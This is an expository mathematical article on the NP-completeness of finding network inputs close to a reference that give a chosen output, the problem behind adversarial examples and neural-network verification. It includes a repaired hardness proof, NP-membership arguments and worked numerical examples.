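# The computational complexity of finding an input that gives a chosen network output and stays close to a given input

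## What is being asked for, and what does NP-complete mean?

A neural network that classifies images turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. Running the network forwards takes little computation. It is harder to work backwards and determine whether any input close to a given one produces a chosen output. We call this the input synthesis problem.

People who attack image classifiers face this problem when they look for a barely altered photograph that the classifier mislabels. People who certify networks for aircraft face it too, but they hope no such input exists. Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia stated a general form of the problem in 2021, called it Bidirectional One-Shot Synthesis (BOSS), and argued that it is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but probably no method can solve every case quickly.

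### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU network, the hidden units apply max(0, z), so a hidden unit passes on a positive z unchanged ("on") and replaces a negative z with zero ("off").

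Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and two labels, A and B:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- z_A = 2 − 2h1 − 2h2
- z_B = 2h1 + 2h2

The two hidden values always add up to the distance between x1 and x2, so this network outputs A when the inputs differ by less than a half and B when they differ by more.

The raw scores z_A and z_B are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. p_A is e^(z_A) divided by e^(z_A) + e^(z_B), and p_B is e^(z_B) divided by the same sum. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the first hidden unit has the value 0.2 and the second is off, so the logits are 1.6 and 0.4 and the probabilities are about 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B. Adding 10 to both logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits.

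The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. When the pattern is (on, off), the network is linear, and z_B − z_A equals 4(x1 − x2) − 2. When it is (off, on), the network is also linear, and the formula is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. The inputs that get label B therefore form two separate triangles in opposite corners of the square, so finding one requires choosing which corner to search. This is easy with two hidden units, but a network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n patterns.

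### What counts as close

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three distances commonly used for images: L0, L2 and L∞ (L-infinity). L1 is also common. Which changes count as small depends on the distance, as the shortest route from (0.6, 0.4) to label B shows. To reach B, the gap between the inputs has to grow from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Distance | What it measures | Smallest distance to label B | An input at that distance |
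|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many coordinates change | 1 | (0.9, 0.4) |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 | (0.9, 0.4) or (0.75, 0.25) |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | about 0.21 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.15 | (0.75, 0.25) |

(The table counts a tie between the labels as a B. If B has to win outright, the last three distances become limits that no input quite reaches.)

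For an image, an L0 budget lets a few pixels change by any amount, while an L∞ budget lets every pixel change a little. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they decline to pick a best one.

### The formal statement

An instance of the problem consists of a trained network, a reference input x_d, a wanted output distribution p_d and two tolerances, δ_s and δ_c. Write p(x) for the softmax output on input x. The task is to find an x with

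d(x, x_d) ≤ δ_s and D(p(x), p_d) ≤ δ_c.

The function d measures distance between inputs, and D measures distance between probability distributions. The first condition sets the distance budget, and the second is the output constraint. For the small network, d is the L∞ distance and D is the largest gap between matching entries of the two distributions.

The statement covers many cases, largely because p_d can be chosen freely. Suppose an attacker wants label B. Then p_d is (0, 1), which puts all the probability on B. Softmax gives every label some positive probability, so no input produces p_d exactly, and a tolerance is needed. With δ_c = 0.3, the input must give B a probability of at least 0.7, which requires a logit difference of about 0.85 and hence a gap of about 0.71 between x1 and x2. The input (0.86, 0.14) meets this requirement and is 0.26 away from the reference.

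Suppose instead that the attacker only wants to lower the network's confidence. Setting p_d to (0.6, 0.4) keeps A as the most likely label but lowers its probability. The input (0.7, 0.3), at a distance of 0.1 from the original input, gives an output within about 0.001 of this target. For a point on the decision boundary, p_d is (0.5, 0.5), and the input (0.75, 0.25) gives exactly that output. In a network with ten labels, the boundary between two of them corresponds to a p_d with 0.5 for each of those two and zero for the other eight.

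The usual definition of a targeted attack is a little looser than the first of these cases. Carlini and Wagner only require the target label to have the highest probability, and when there are many labels, a probability of 0.3 can be the highest.

Researchers who verify networks study a closely related problem called reachability. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define it as follows: given a network, a set of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, decide whether some input satisfies the first set while its output satisfies the second. An L∞ budget can be written this way, with two inequalities per coordinate, and so can "the logit of B is at least as large as every other logit". An L1 budget can too, if extra ReLU units are added to compute |x| as max(0, 2x) − x. An L2 budget does not fit because it is quadratic, and a lower bound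 on a softmax probability does not fit when there are three or more labels. The two problems overlap heavily but are not the same, so a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Deciding, finding, and finding the closest

The three possible tasks are to decide whether a suitable input exists, to find one, and to find the closest one. In the third task, the distance is minimised instead of being limited by a fixed budget.

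If a program can answer yes or no for any budget, binary search can use it to find how far away the closest input is. In the small network, with B as the target, the smallest workable L∞ budget is between 0 and 1. The search tries the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the smallest workable budget, and repeats. Budgets of 0.5 and 0.25 get a yes, 0.125 gets a no, 0.1875 and 0.15625 get a yes, and 0.1406 and 0.1484 get a no. After these seven questions, the smallest workable budget is known to be between 0.148 and 0.156 (the true value is 0.15). Twenty questions would determine it to within a millionth.

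*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) states that reaching an accuracy of ε takes a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε). The procedure also returns a lower bound, because each "no" proves that no suitable input exists within the distance tested. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) applies the same search to a small digit classifier. The search started from an input that an attack had already found, because each question took a lot of computation and a good starting point made several of them unnecessary.

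We can also use a program that only answers yes or no to find an actual input, provided that the constraints are linear and the program accepts conditions on hidden units. After a yes, we ask again with the added condition that the first ReLU unit is on. If the answer is now no, we require that unit to be off instead. We then do the same for each remaining unit, keeping the earlier conditions, so one question per unit fixes the whole activation pattern. With the pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard fast method for systems of linear inequalities, finds the input.

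In theory, then, the three tasks are close to equally hard, but they differ in practice. An attack that finds a suitable input settles the decision problem, but a failed attack leaves it open because the attack may have missed an input.

Different communities started from different versions of the problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the closest input by minimising the L2 size of a change to an image, subject to the network giving the changed image a chosen label. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the results. They called the exact computation "a hard problem" without offering a proof, and used an approximate optimiser instead. This produced a hardly distinguishable, misclassified image for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied.

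*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) brought the decision version to prominence. The paper checked prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which needs a proof that no bad input exists, not just a failure to find one. It also argued that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange later found gaps in that argument and repaired them. The 2021 BOSS paper widened the output constraint from a label to a whole distribution and proposed building the input from scratch with a generative network.

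The same search also has a more benign use. Someone refused a loan by a bank's model may want to know the smallest change to their circumstances that would have got the loan approved. Researchers call the answer a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) states that, with the right distance function, finding the closest such case is the same as finding the smallest adversarial change. Karimi and colleagues point out, however, that an adversarial change should escape human notice, whereas a counterfactual should be plausible and something the person can act on. They therefore add constraints that rule out, say, a lower age. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent. Hardness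 results from one literature often transfer to the other.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory mostly studies decision problems, so the label "NP-complete" applies to the yes-or-no version of the problem. The size of an instance is the number of digits needed to write down all the weights, the reference input, the chosen output and the tolerances.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster. For example, the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested had 300 ReLU units each. The cube of 300 is 27 million, while 2^300, the number of conceivable activation patterns, has 91 digits.

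A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For input synthesis, the proof can be the input itself, since a computer can run the network on it and check the two conditions. This assumes that some solution has few enough digits to write down, which needs a separate argument. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are equal, but most computer scientists believe they are not.

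Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem Q to problem R is a fast translation that turns each instance of Q into an instance of R with the same answer. Anybody with a fast method for R then has one for Q, so R is at least as hard as Q. To prove that the network problem is hard, one must therefore start from a problem already known to be hard and build, for each of its instances, a network whose answer matches. Karimi and colleagues translate in the other direction, turning networks into logical formulas that they hand to a general-purpose solver. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the network problem is hard, since easy problems can be translated into formulas too.

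A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true, is NP-complete. Richard Karp used this result in 1972 to show that 21 more problems are NP-complete. Because reductions can be chained, reducing any one of these problems to a new problem is enough to prove the new one NP-hard. Katz and colleagues start from a version of satisfiability, and the BOSS proof starts from the clique problem, which concerns groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that if the decision version is hard, so is the closest-input version, because anyone who knows the smallest distance can compare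 it with the budget.

### When the hoped-for answer is no

Someone defending a network asks the opposite question, whether the network is robust. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if every input within L∞ distance δ gets the same label. One counterexample refutes robustness, but confirming it means ruling out counterexamples throughout the region. This problem belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose *no* answers have short, checkable proofs.

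For the small network, a proof that no suitable input exists takes two lines. With a budget of 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4), x1 is at most 0.7 and x2 is at least 0.3, so x1 exceeds x2 by at most 0.4. x1 also never falls below x2, and label B needs a gap of 0.5. For a larger network, the same kind of argument may have to cover a vast number of activation patterns one by one. Nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of this kind. If one existed for an NP-complete problem, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

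Papers on verification often describe proving a property of a network as NP-complete. Strictly, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the property holds is co-NP-complete. The distinction doesn't affect running time, since an algorithm that always answers one question correctly answers the other by swapping yes and no. But a single input that anyone can check quickly is enough to prove a violation, while there may be no comparably short proof that the property holds.

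### Worst cases and growing families

All these terms describe how the computation required grows over an infinite family of instances, judged by the hardest instance of each size. One trained network with one photograph is a single instance with no growth rate, so it cannot be NP-complete. Because the network is part of the instance, a hardness proof may use weights that training would never produce, and the proofs for this problem do build their networks by hand.

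If P and NP differ, no algorithm for input synthesis can be both correct and run in polynomial time on every instance. An algorithm could still be fast on nearly every network that people train, or always fast but occasionally wrong. Katz and colleagues accept that their own method must do badly in the worst case, but found that it could skip many of the ReLU units during the search and prove several properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Artelt and colleagues, whose survey consists almost entirely of worst-case results, ask for more work on average-case performance because existing heuristics often find useful inputs, even though they don't guarantee finding the closest one.

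## How is the problem proved NP-hard?

*BOSS* (Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, 2021) proves input synthesis NP-hard by starting from the clique problem (CLIQUE), which is on Karp's 1972 list. An instance of CLIQUE consists of a number k and a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. The question is whether the graph has a k-clique, a group of k vertices with an edge between every two of them. If the vertices are people and the edges are acquaintances, a k-clique is k people who all know each other. Checking one group takes little time, but a graph with 100 vertices has about 17 trillion groups of ten, and no known method is fast on every graph.

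The translation gives the network one input per vertex. An input of 1 puts the vertex in the group, and 0 leaves it out. The maximum allowed distance limits the size of the group, and the output depends on how many edges the group contains.

### From a graph to a network

Take a graph with n vertices and m edges. Alkhouri and colleagues build the following instance, where ε is a small positive number that depends on k:

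- The reference input is all zeros.
- The distance is the mean squared error, which here is the sum of the squared inputs divided by n. The budget is k/n, so the squares may add up to at most k.
- Each vertex i has a hidden ReLU unit with the value max(0, x_i + ε − 1).
- Each edge between vertices i and j has a hidden ReLU unit with the value max(0, x_i + x_j + ε − 2).
- The vertex units add up to one logit and the edge units to another. Softmax turns these two logits into two probabilities.

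We call the two sums the vertex logit and the edge logit. A vertex unit stays off until its input passes 1 − ε, and it has the value ε when the input is 1. An edge unit works like a logical "and". When no input exceeds 1, the unit is on only if both its inputs are above 1 − ε, and it reaches ε only if both are 1.

Suppose the graph has a k-clique. Set the inputs for its vertices to 1 and the others to 0. The squares of the inputs add up to k, which uses the whole budget. The k vertex units give a vertex logit of εk, and the clique's k(k − 1)/2 edges give an edge logit of εk(k − 1)/2. The target output distribution is the softmax of these two logits, and the tolerance δ_c is zero.

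For k = 4 we can use ε = 0.1. As an example, suppose a graph has five vertices, where vertices 1 to 4 form a clique and vertex 5 has an edge only to vertex 1. The network has 5 vertex units and 7 edge units, and the budget is 4/5. The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) gives a vertex logit of 0.4 and an edge logit of 0.6, so the probabilities are about 0.450 and 0.550, which are the target values. If we delete the edge between vertices 3 and 4, the graph no longer has a 4-clique. The same input then gives logits of 0.4 and 0.5 and probabilities of about 0.475 and 0.525, which differ from the target.

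The network has n + m hidden units, and a computer can construct it in polynomial time, as a reduction requires. We have seen that a graph with a k-clique always gives a solvable instance. We still have to show that a graph without a k-clique gives an instance with no solution, not even one with fractional inputs that don't correspond to any set of vertices.

### Where the published argument falls short

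We found that this second half needs repair. The repair, the counterexamples and the gap described below are our own work, not the paper's.

In the proof by Alkhouri and colleagues, the vertex logit must equal εk to meet the target. Each vertex unit contributes at most ε, so at least k inputs must be above 1 − ε. The budget allows at most k such inputs, so there are exactly k. The edge logit must then equal εk(k − 1)/2, which k vertices can produce only if every two of them share an edge.

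This would be correct if the target fixed each logit and no input exceeded 1. But softmax, as we saw, depends only on the difference between the logits. Since k(k − 1)/2 − k equals k(k − 3)/2, all that the target requires is

edge logit − vertex logit = εk(k − 3)/2.

So the first step, that the vertex logit must be εk, doesn't follow.

The reduction gives wrong answers for small k. When k = 3, the required difference is zero, and the all-zero reference input already has two logits of zero, so every graph gets a yes, whether or not it contains a triangle. When k = 2, the required difference is −ε, and setting a single input to 1 produces it even in a graph with no edges.

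The translation can avoid these failures by solving those cases itself. It checks every group of two or three vertices, in time at most proportional to n³, and outputs a fixed yes or no instance. CLIQUE is still NP-hard when k is at least 4, so we assume this bound from here on.

### The repair

We need to show that if no input exceeds 1, only a k-clique can produce the required difference.

The paper sets ε to 1 − √(1 − 1/(k + 1)), which is about 0.106 for k = 4. This value is irrational for every k, so it can't be written exactly as a network weight. The argument also works for smaller values, and we use 1/(2(k + 1)), which is 0.1 for k = 4.

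An input counts as high if it is above 1 − ε. At most k inputs can be high, because the squares of k + 1 high inputs would add up to more than (k + 1)(1 − ε)². Since (1 − ε)² is greater than 1 − 2ε, which equals k/(k + 1), that sum would exceed the budget of k. For example, when k = 4, ε is 0.1, and the squares of five inputs above 0.9 would add up to more than 4.05, which exceeds the budget of 4.

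Inputs that aren't high don't affect the output, because their vertex units are off and so are the edge units connected to them. Those edge units are off because the input at the other end is at most 1, so the two inputs can't add up to more than 2 − ε.

That leaves at most k high inputs, each between 1 − ε and 1. In this range, each vertex unit is linear in its input. Each edge unit is convex, which means that its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. If we add up convex functions and subtract linear ones, the result is still convex, so the logit difference is a convex function of the high inputs. (Over the whole range from 0 to 1 it isn't, because there the vertex units bend too, and we are subtracting them.)

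A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. We can therefore move each high input in turn to 1 − ε or 1, whichever gives the larger difference. No move lowers the difference. After the last one, every high input is at an end of its range, and the input as a whole is at a corner of the box of allowed values.

Suppose that j inputs are at 1 at a corner, and that there are q edges among their vertices. The vertex logit is εj. The edge logit is εq, because an edge with one end at 1 and the other at 1 − ε contributes zero. The edge logit minus the vertex logit is therefore ε(q − j), where j is at most k.

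For k = 4, the required difference is 2ε, and only a 4-clique reaches it. A 4-clique has four vertices and all six edges between them, which gives 2ε. Four vertices with five edges give ε. Three vertices have at most three edges, so they give at most zero. One or two vertices give at most −ε, and an empty group gives zero.

The general case works the same way. With k inputs at 1, the difference reaches εk(k − 3)/2 only if all k(k − 1)/2 edges are present. With fewer than k inputs at 1, the difference is at most ε(k − 1)(k − 4)/2, which is ε(k − 2) too small. So the published conclusion is correct for k ≥ 4, as long as the inputs can't exceed 1.

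### Why the inputs must not exceed 1

The proof in the BOSS paper fails unless input values are restricted to between 0 and 1, but the paper states this restriction only in the proof's description of the input layer. Its formal definition of the problem allows any list of real numbers as input. The authors may have meant the restriction to apply throughout, since they also define distances as numbers between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is only guaranteed to be in that range if the inputs are. The restriction is also natural for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

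Without the edge between vertices 3 and 4, the five-vertex graph has no 4-clique, but vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. The input (16/15, 16/15, 16/15, 0, 0) is within the budget of 4, since its squares add up to about 3.41. Each of the three vertex units has the value 16/15 − 0.9, or 1/6, so the vertex logit is 0.5. Each of the triangle's edge units has the value 32/15 − 1.9, or 7/30, so the edge logit is 0.7. The difference is exactly 0.2, so the output matches the target, and the network instance has a solution even though the graph has no 4-clique.

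Fixing each logit separately, instead of fixing the probabilities, would rule out this counterexample, which has logits of 0.5 and 0.7, but not a second one in the same graph. Vertex 1 has edges to vertices 2, 3 and 4, and the input (1.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0) turns on only one vertex unit, with the value 0.4, and three edge units, with the value 0.2 each. The logits are 0.4 and 0.6, exactly those of a 4-clique. The input would give these logits even if the graph had no triangle.

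| Graph | Input | Sum of squares (limit 4) | Vertex logit | Edge logit | Difference (target 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the 4-clique | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| edge 3–4 deleted | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| edge 3–4 deleted | (16/15, 16/15, 16/15, 0, 0) | 3.41 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| edge 3–4 deleted | (1.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0) | 3.61 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both counterexamples work because an input above 1 can raise an edge unit above ε, its maximum when no input exceeds 1. Three edges can then contribute at least as much to the edge logit as the six edges of a 4-clique.

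The simplest remedy is to add the limit to the definition of the problem. Alternatively, we can change the network. For each input, we add a hidden unit with the value max(0, x_i − 1) and connect it to the vertex logit with weight n. If we reduce an input from above 1 to 1, the edge logit falls by at most n − 1 times the reduction, because a vertex has at most n − 1 edges, while the vertex logit falls by more than n times the reduction. The difference therefore increases, and the input moves closer to the reference. The largest difference within the budget must then occur where no input exceeds 1, and there the new units are off and the repaired proof applies. In the triangle example, the new units add 1 to the vertex logit, which changes the difference from 0.2 to −0.8.

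With these n extra units, the problem is NP-hard as the BOSS paper defines it, with unrestricted inputs and a single hidden layer. NP-completeness also requires the problem to be in NP, which this proof does not show.

### Hardness does not need an exact match

The published reduction requires two probability distributions to match exactly, which might seem to be what makes the problem hard. The difference between a probability of 0.5498 and one of 0.5499 doesn't matter to someone attacking a classifier, and a computer with rounding errors couldn't confirm an exact match. The target probabilities are also irrational when k is at least 4, so nobody can write them out in full.

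The repaired proof removes this worry. At a corner, the logit difference is ε times a whole number. If the graph has a k-clique, the largest difference is εk(k − 3)/2. If it doesn't, the largest difference is at least ε lower, and no fractional input gives a larger difference than the best corner.

For k = 4, the best difference is 0.2 with a clique and at most 0.1 without one. The second probability is then about 0.550 in the first case and at most about 0.525 in the second. We can round the target to (0.45, 0.55) and allow each probability to be off by 0.01 without changing any answer.

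The gap also lets us replace the target distribution with an ordinary target class. We add a constant to the vertex logit that lies halfway between the two cases. This constant is εk(k − 3)/2 − ε/2 in general, and 0.15 for k = 4. With a 4-clique, the vertex and edge logits are 0.55 and 0.6, so the edge label wins. If one edge is missing, the same input gives 0.55 and 0.5, and the vertex label wins. Without a 4-clique, no input within the budget makes the edge label win. The all-zero reference input has logits of 0.15 and 0, so its label is "vertex". The problem is now to decide whether a change within the budget can switch the label from "vertex" to "edge", which is a targeted attack in the usual sense.

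The proof also works when the network must give a confident answer. After the constant is added, the edge logit can lead by up to 0.05 if the graph has a 4-clique, and otherwise always trails by at least 0.05. Multiplying the constant and all the weights into the two logits by 44 increases these margins to 2.2, so the edge label can reach a probability of just over 0.9 if there is a 4-clique and cannot exceed 0.1 if there isn't. For larger k, the multiplier only has to grow in proportion to k + 1. An attacker who asks for a probability of 1 and accepts anything above 0.5 therefore also faces an NP-hard problem.

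### What the distance budget contributes

The reduction uses the distance budget only to stop the attacker from switching on more than k inputs, so any distance that enforces this limit will work. An L2 budget of √k is equivalent to a mean squared error budget of k/n. An L1 budget of k also works, since if k = 4, for example, five inputs above 0.9 add up to more than 4.5. An L0 budget of k limits the number of changed inputs directly.

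An L∞ budget limits the size of each change but not how many inputs change. With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can set every input to 1. The corner argument still applies, and the largest logit difference is ε times the largest value of q − j over groups of vertices of any size. Finding the group with the largest value is like choosing projects when each edge earns one unit of profit and each vertex costs one unit. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this problem in polynomial time, so these particular networks are easy to attack under L∞.

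The L∞ problem is still hard in general, because reductions from satisfiability produce other networks for which it is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives more such networks, using a reduction that also starts from a clique problem but needs neither a budget nor a limit on the inputs.

The reduction starts from a version of the clique problem in which each vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether there is a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour instead of one per vertex. The construction assigns each vertex a code number, and the value of each input selects the vertex of that colour with the matching code number. The code numbers form a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two code numbers identifies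 the pair. One such set begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21.

Every three hidden ReLU units form a narrow spike, a function that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. For each colour, every vertex of that colour has a spike around its code number, and the spike reaches zero at a distance of 1/8. For each pair of colours, every edge between them has a spike around the sum of its endpoints' code numbers, and the spike reaches zero at a distance of 1/4. The output is the sum of all the spikes.

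Suppose there are three colours, with vertex codes 1 and 2 for the first, 4 and 8 for the second, and 13 and 21 for the third. If the vertices with codes 1, 4 and 13 form a triangle, each number in the input (1, 4, 13) is at the top of a vertex spike. The pairwise sums 5, 14 and 17 are each at the top of an edge spike, so the output is 6. If the edge between 4 and 13 is missing, there is no spike around 17 and the output is 5.

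Intermediate inputs can't raise the output above 5 without a triangle either. Each colour and each pair of colours contributes at most 1, so the output exceeds 5 only if all six contributions are positive. Each input must then be within 1/8 of some vertex's code number. The sum of two such inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their codes, and in that range the pair's contribution is positive only if an edge joins the two vertices. The three vertices therefore form a triangle. In general, the largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the wanted clique exists and is lower by at least 1 if it doesn't.

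Very large inputs don't increase this network's output, because they are past the last spike. In the BOSS network, a unit's value keeps growing with its input, so that proof has to limit the inputs. Froese and colleagues then use their gap in much the same way as we used ours above. They add 1 − k − k(k − 1)/2 to the output, so that its maximum is 1 if the clique exists and it is never positive otherwise. This reduces the question of the output's exact maximum to whether the output can be positive.

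We can get an input synthesis problem with an L∞ budget by using the all-zero input as the reference and the largest code number as the budget. If there is a clique, the input that encodes it is within the budget, and if there isn't, no input makes the output positive.

The problem is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already proved this in a different way, for any output threshold and any set of allowed inputs that contains a solid region, however small. According to that paper, earlier proofs needed either many hidden layers or more outputs than inputs, and this case had been open.

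The repaired BOSS network also covers part of that case. The difference between its two logits is a single number computed with one hidden layer, and an L1 budget limits the inputs to a region bounded by flat faces, as verification problems usually require. The 2021 construction was therefore stronger than claimed, although the published proof did not establish this.

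## Is a solution always easy to check?

The obvious short proof of a yes answer is a suitable input x, which a checker can run through the network. Alkhouri and colleagues give this argument in one sentence, and Katz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017.

The argument doesn't show that x is short, meaning that its number of digits is at most a fixed power of the instance's size. Since x consists of real numbers, it could have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out this gap in the 2017 proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and added in a footnote that an extended version of the 2017 paper still has it.

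### Solutions that are too long to write down

For some networks, no solution can be written as a finite decimal. If a unit squares its input instead of applying max(0, z), and the output must be exactly 2, the only solutions are √2 and −√2, which are irrational.

Whole-number solutions can be too long as well. Suppose a network of squaring units has 30 inputs, where the first input must be 2 and the output constraint forces each later input to be the square of the one before. The inputs are then 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, and the last has more than 160 million digits, although the network fits on a page.

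ReLU networks turn out not to behave like this, but that needs a proof.

### Checking the activation pattern instead

Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate (the short proof that the checker receives). Theirs is the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. Assume for now that all the weights are fractions and that the distance budget and the output constraint are both sets of linear inequalities. Given a pattern, the checker does the following:

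1. For each unit that the pattern marks as on, it writes down z ≥ 0 and h = z, where z is the unit's weighted input and h its output.
2. For each unit marked as off, it writes down z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
3. It adds the inequalities for the distance budget and the output constraint.
4. It solves the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

Any solution is a genuine one, because the inequalities in the first two steps ensure that the real network has this pattern on that input. In the other direction, if a suitable input exists, its own pattern passes the check. (If z is exactly zero, the unit can count as on or off, since h is zero either way.)

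We can try this on the small network from the first section, which has the hidden units h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1). The reference input is (0.6, 0.4) and the L∞ budget is 0.2, so x1 must stay between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6. The target is label B, which requires h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5.

| Pattern | What the on/off conditions imply | Largest possible h1 + h2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
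| (on, off) | x1 ≥ x2, and h1 + h2 = x1 − x2 | 0.6 | yes |
| (off, on) | x2 ≥ x1, and h1 + h2 = x2 − x1 | 0.2 | no |
| (on, on) | x1 = x2 | 0 | no |
| (off, off) | x1 = x2 | 0 | no |

The certificate is "on, off". With this pattern, the solutions form a triangle with corners (0.7, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3). A checker given "off, on" would find no solution and learn nothing about the other patterns. NP allows this because it only requires that some certificate passes when the answer is yes and none passes when it is no. The checker solves one linear program, while someone without a certificate might have to try all 2^n patterns.

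If z_B must be strictly greater than z_A, the checker maximises z_B − z_A and tests whether the maximum is positive. Here the maximum is 0.4, at (0.8, 0.2).

### Why the input works as a certificate after all

The same proof limits the number of digits in x. The solutions for a given pattern form a region with flat faces. The distance budget keeps this region bounded, so if it isn't empty, it has at least one corner. Each corner is the solution of the linear equations formed by the constraints that hold with equality there. For example, the corner (0.8, 0.3) solves x1 = 0.8 and x1 − x2 = 0.5.

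Cramer's rule, a formula for solving such systems, gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants. If there are n equations whose coefficients are whole numbers of at most b bits, each determinant has at most about n(b + log₂ n) bits. (If some coefficients are fractions, clearing the denominators makes b larger, but it remains polynomial.) With 100 equations and 10-bit coefficients, that is about 1,700 bits, or 500 decimal digits. This is long for one pixel value, but the length grows polynomially rather than exponentially. The same is true for deep networks, because the equations can treat the output of every unit as a separate variable, so no coefficient is a product of weights from different layers.

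Every yes instance therefore has a solution short enough to write down, and running the network on it is a valid check. In their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange said they knew of no argument for such a bound, but a year later they derived it as a corollary of their own proof. The 2017 conclusion was right for ReLU networks with linear constraints, although the bound was missing.

### A general rule for piecewise linear networks

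The proof is a special case of an older result in logic about the language of real addition. Statements in this language are about real numbers and use only addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "there exists" and "for every". Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that deciding whether such a statement is true is NP-complete if "there exists" is the only quantifier. Each switch between the two quantifiers moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of presumably ever harder classes that starts with NP and co-NP.

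Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that this language can describe a whole network briefly. Each ReLU unit becomes

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0),

and joining these formulas with "and" gives a description whose length is proportional to the size of the network. Adding the linear constraints and putting "there exists an x" in front gives an input synthesis problem, which is therefore in NP. Wurm's lemma covers every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, including functions with jumps, such as a step from 0 to 1. It also allows "or" in the output constraint, so it covers an attacker who will accept any label except the right one.

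The lemma also applies to harder questions, such as whether a network has a backdoor. A backdoor is a patch of pixels that makes the network give a chosen label to every image containing it. The question is whether *there exists* a patch such that *every* image containing it gets that label. This has one switch of quantifier, so the question belongs to the second level. Wurm proves that it is complete for that level when the patch's pixel values come from a finite list.

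The paper is very recent (25 September 2026), but the result for input synthesis doesn't depend on it, because with a single "there exists", guessing the activation pattern gives the same result as the lemma.

### Which distances fit

The same proof works for L∞ and L1 budgets, since both can be written as linear inequalities (for L1, with some extra ReLU units). It also works for L0 budgets if the certificate lists the coordinates that change and the checker fixes the others at their reference values.

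With an L2 budget, once the pattern is fixed, finding the closest input means minimising a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1979 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time.

To show membership in NP, we only need the closest input to be short to write down. If the reference input isn't itself a solution, the closest point of the region is where a perpendicular from the reference meets a face, edge or corner. That point again solves a system of linear equations, so the determinant bound applies. In the small network, the closest input with label B is (0.75, 0.25). Its distance from the reference is √0.045, which is irrational, but the checker can test whether 0.045 is at most δ² instead. The same argument covers the mean squared error in the BOSS proof.

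Wurm considers the opposite requirement, that two inputs be more than δ apart while both give outputs in a given region. Maximising a Euclidean distance over a region with flat faces is NP-hard, unlike minimising it. But if there is a largest distance, it occurs at a corner, and a corner's coordinates are short enough to serve as a certificate, so this problem is also in NP.

The membership argument covers the distance used in the BOSS paper's proof, but not the one used in its experiments. In the experiments, Alkhouri and colleagues set the distance to 1 − SSIM, where SSIM (structural similarity) is a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Within each patch of the image, the score is a ratio of polynomials in the pixel values, so a limit on it need not give a convex region, and its solutions need not lie at points that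 linear equations determine.

### Which outputs fit

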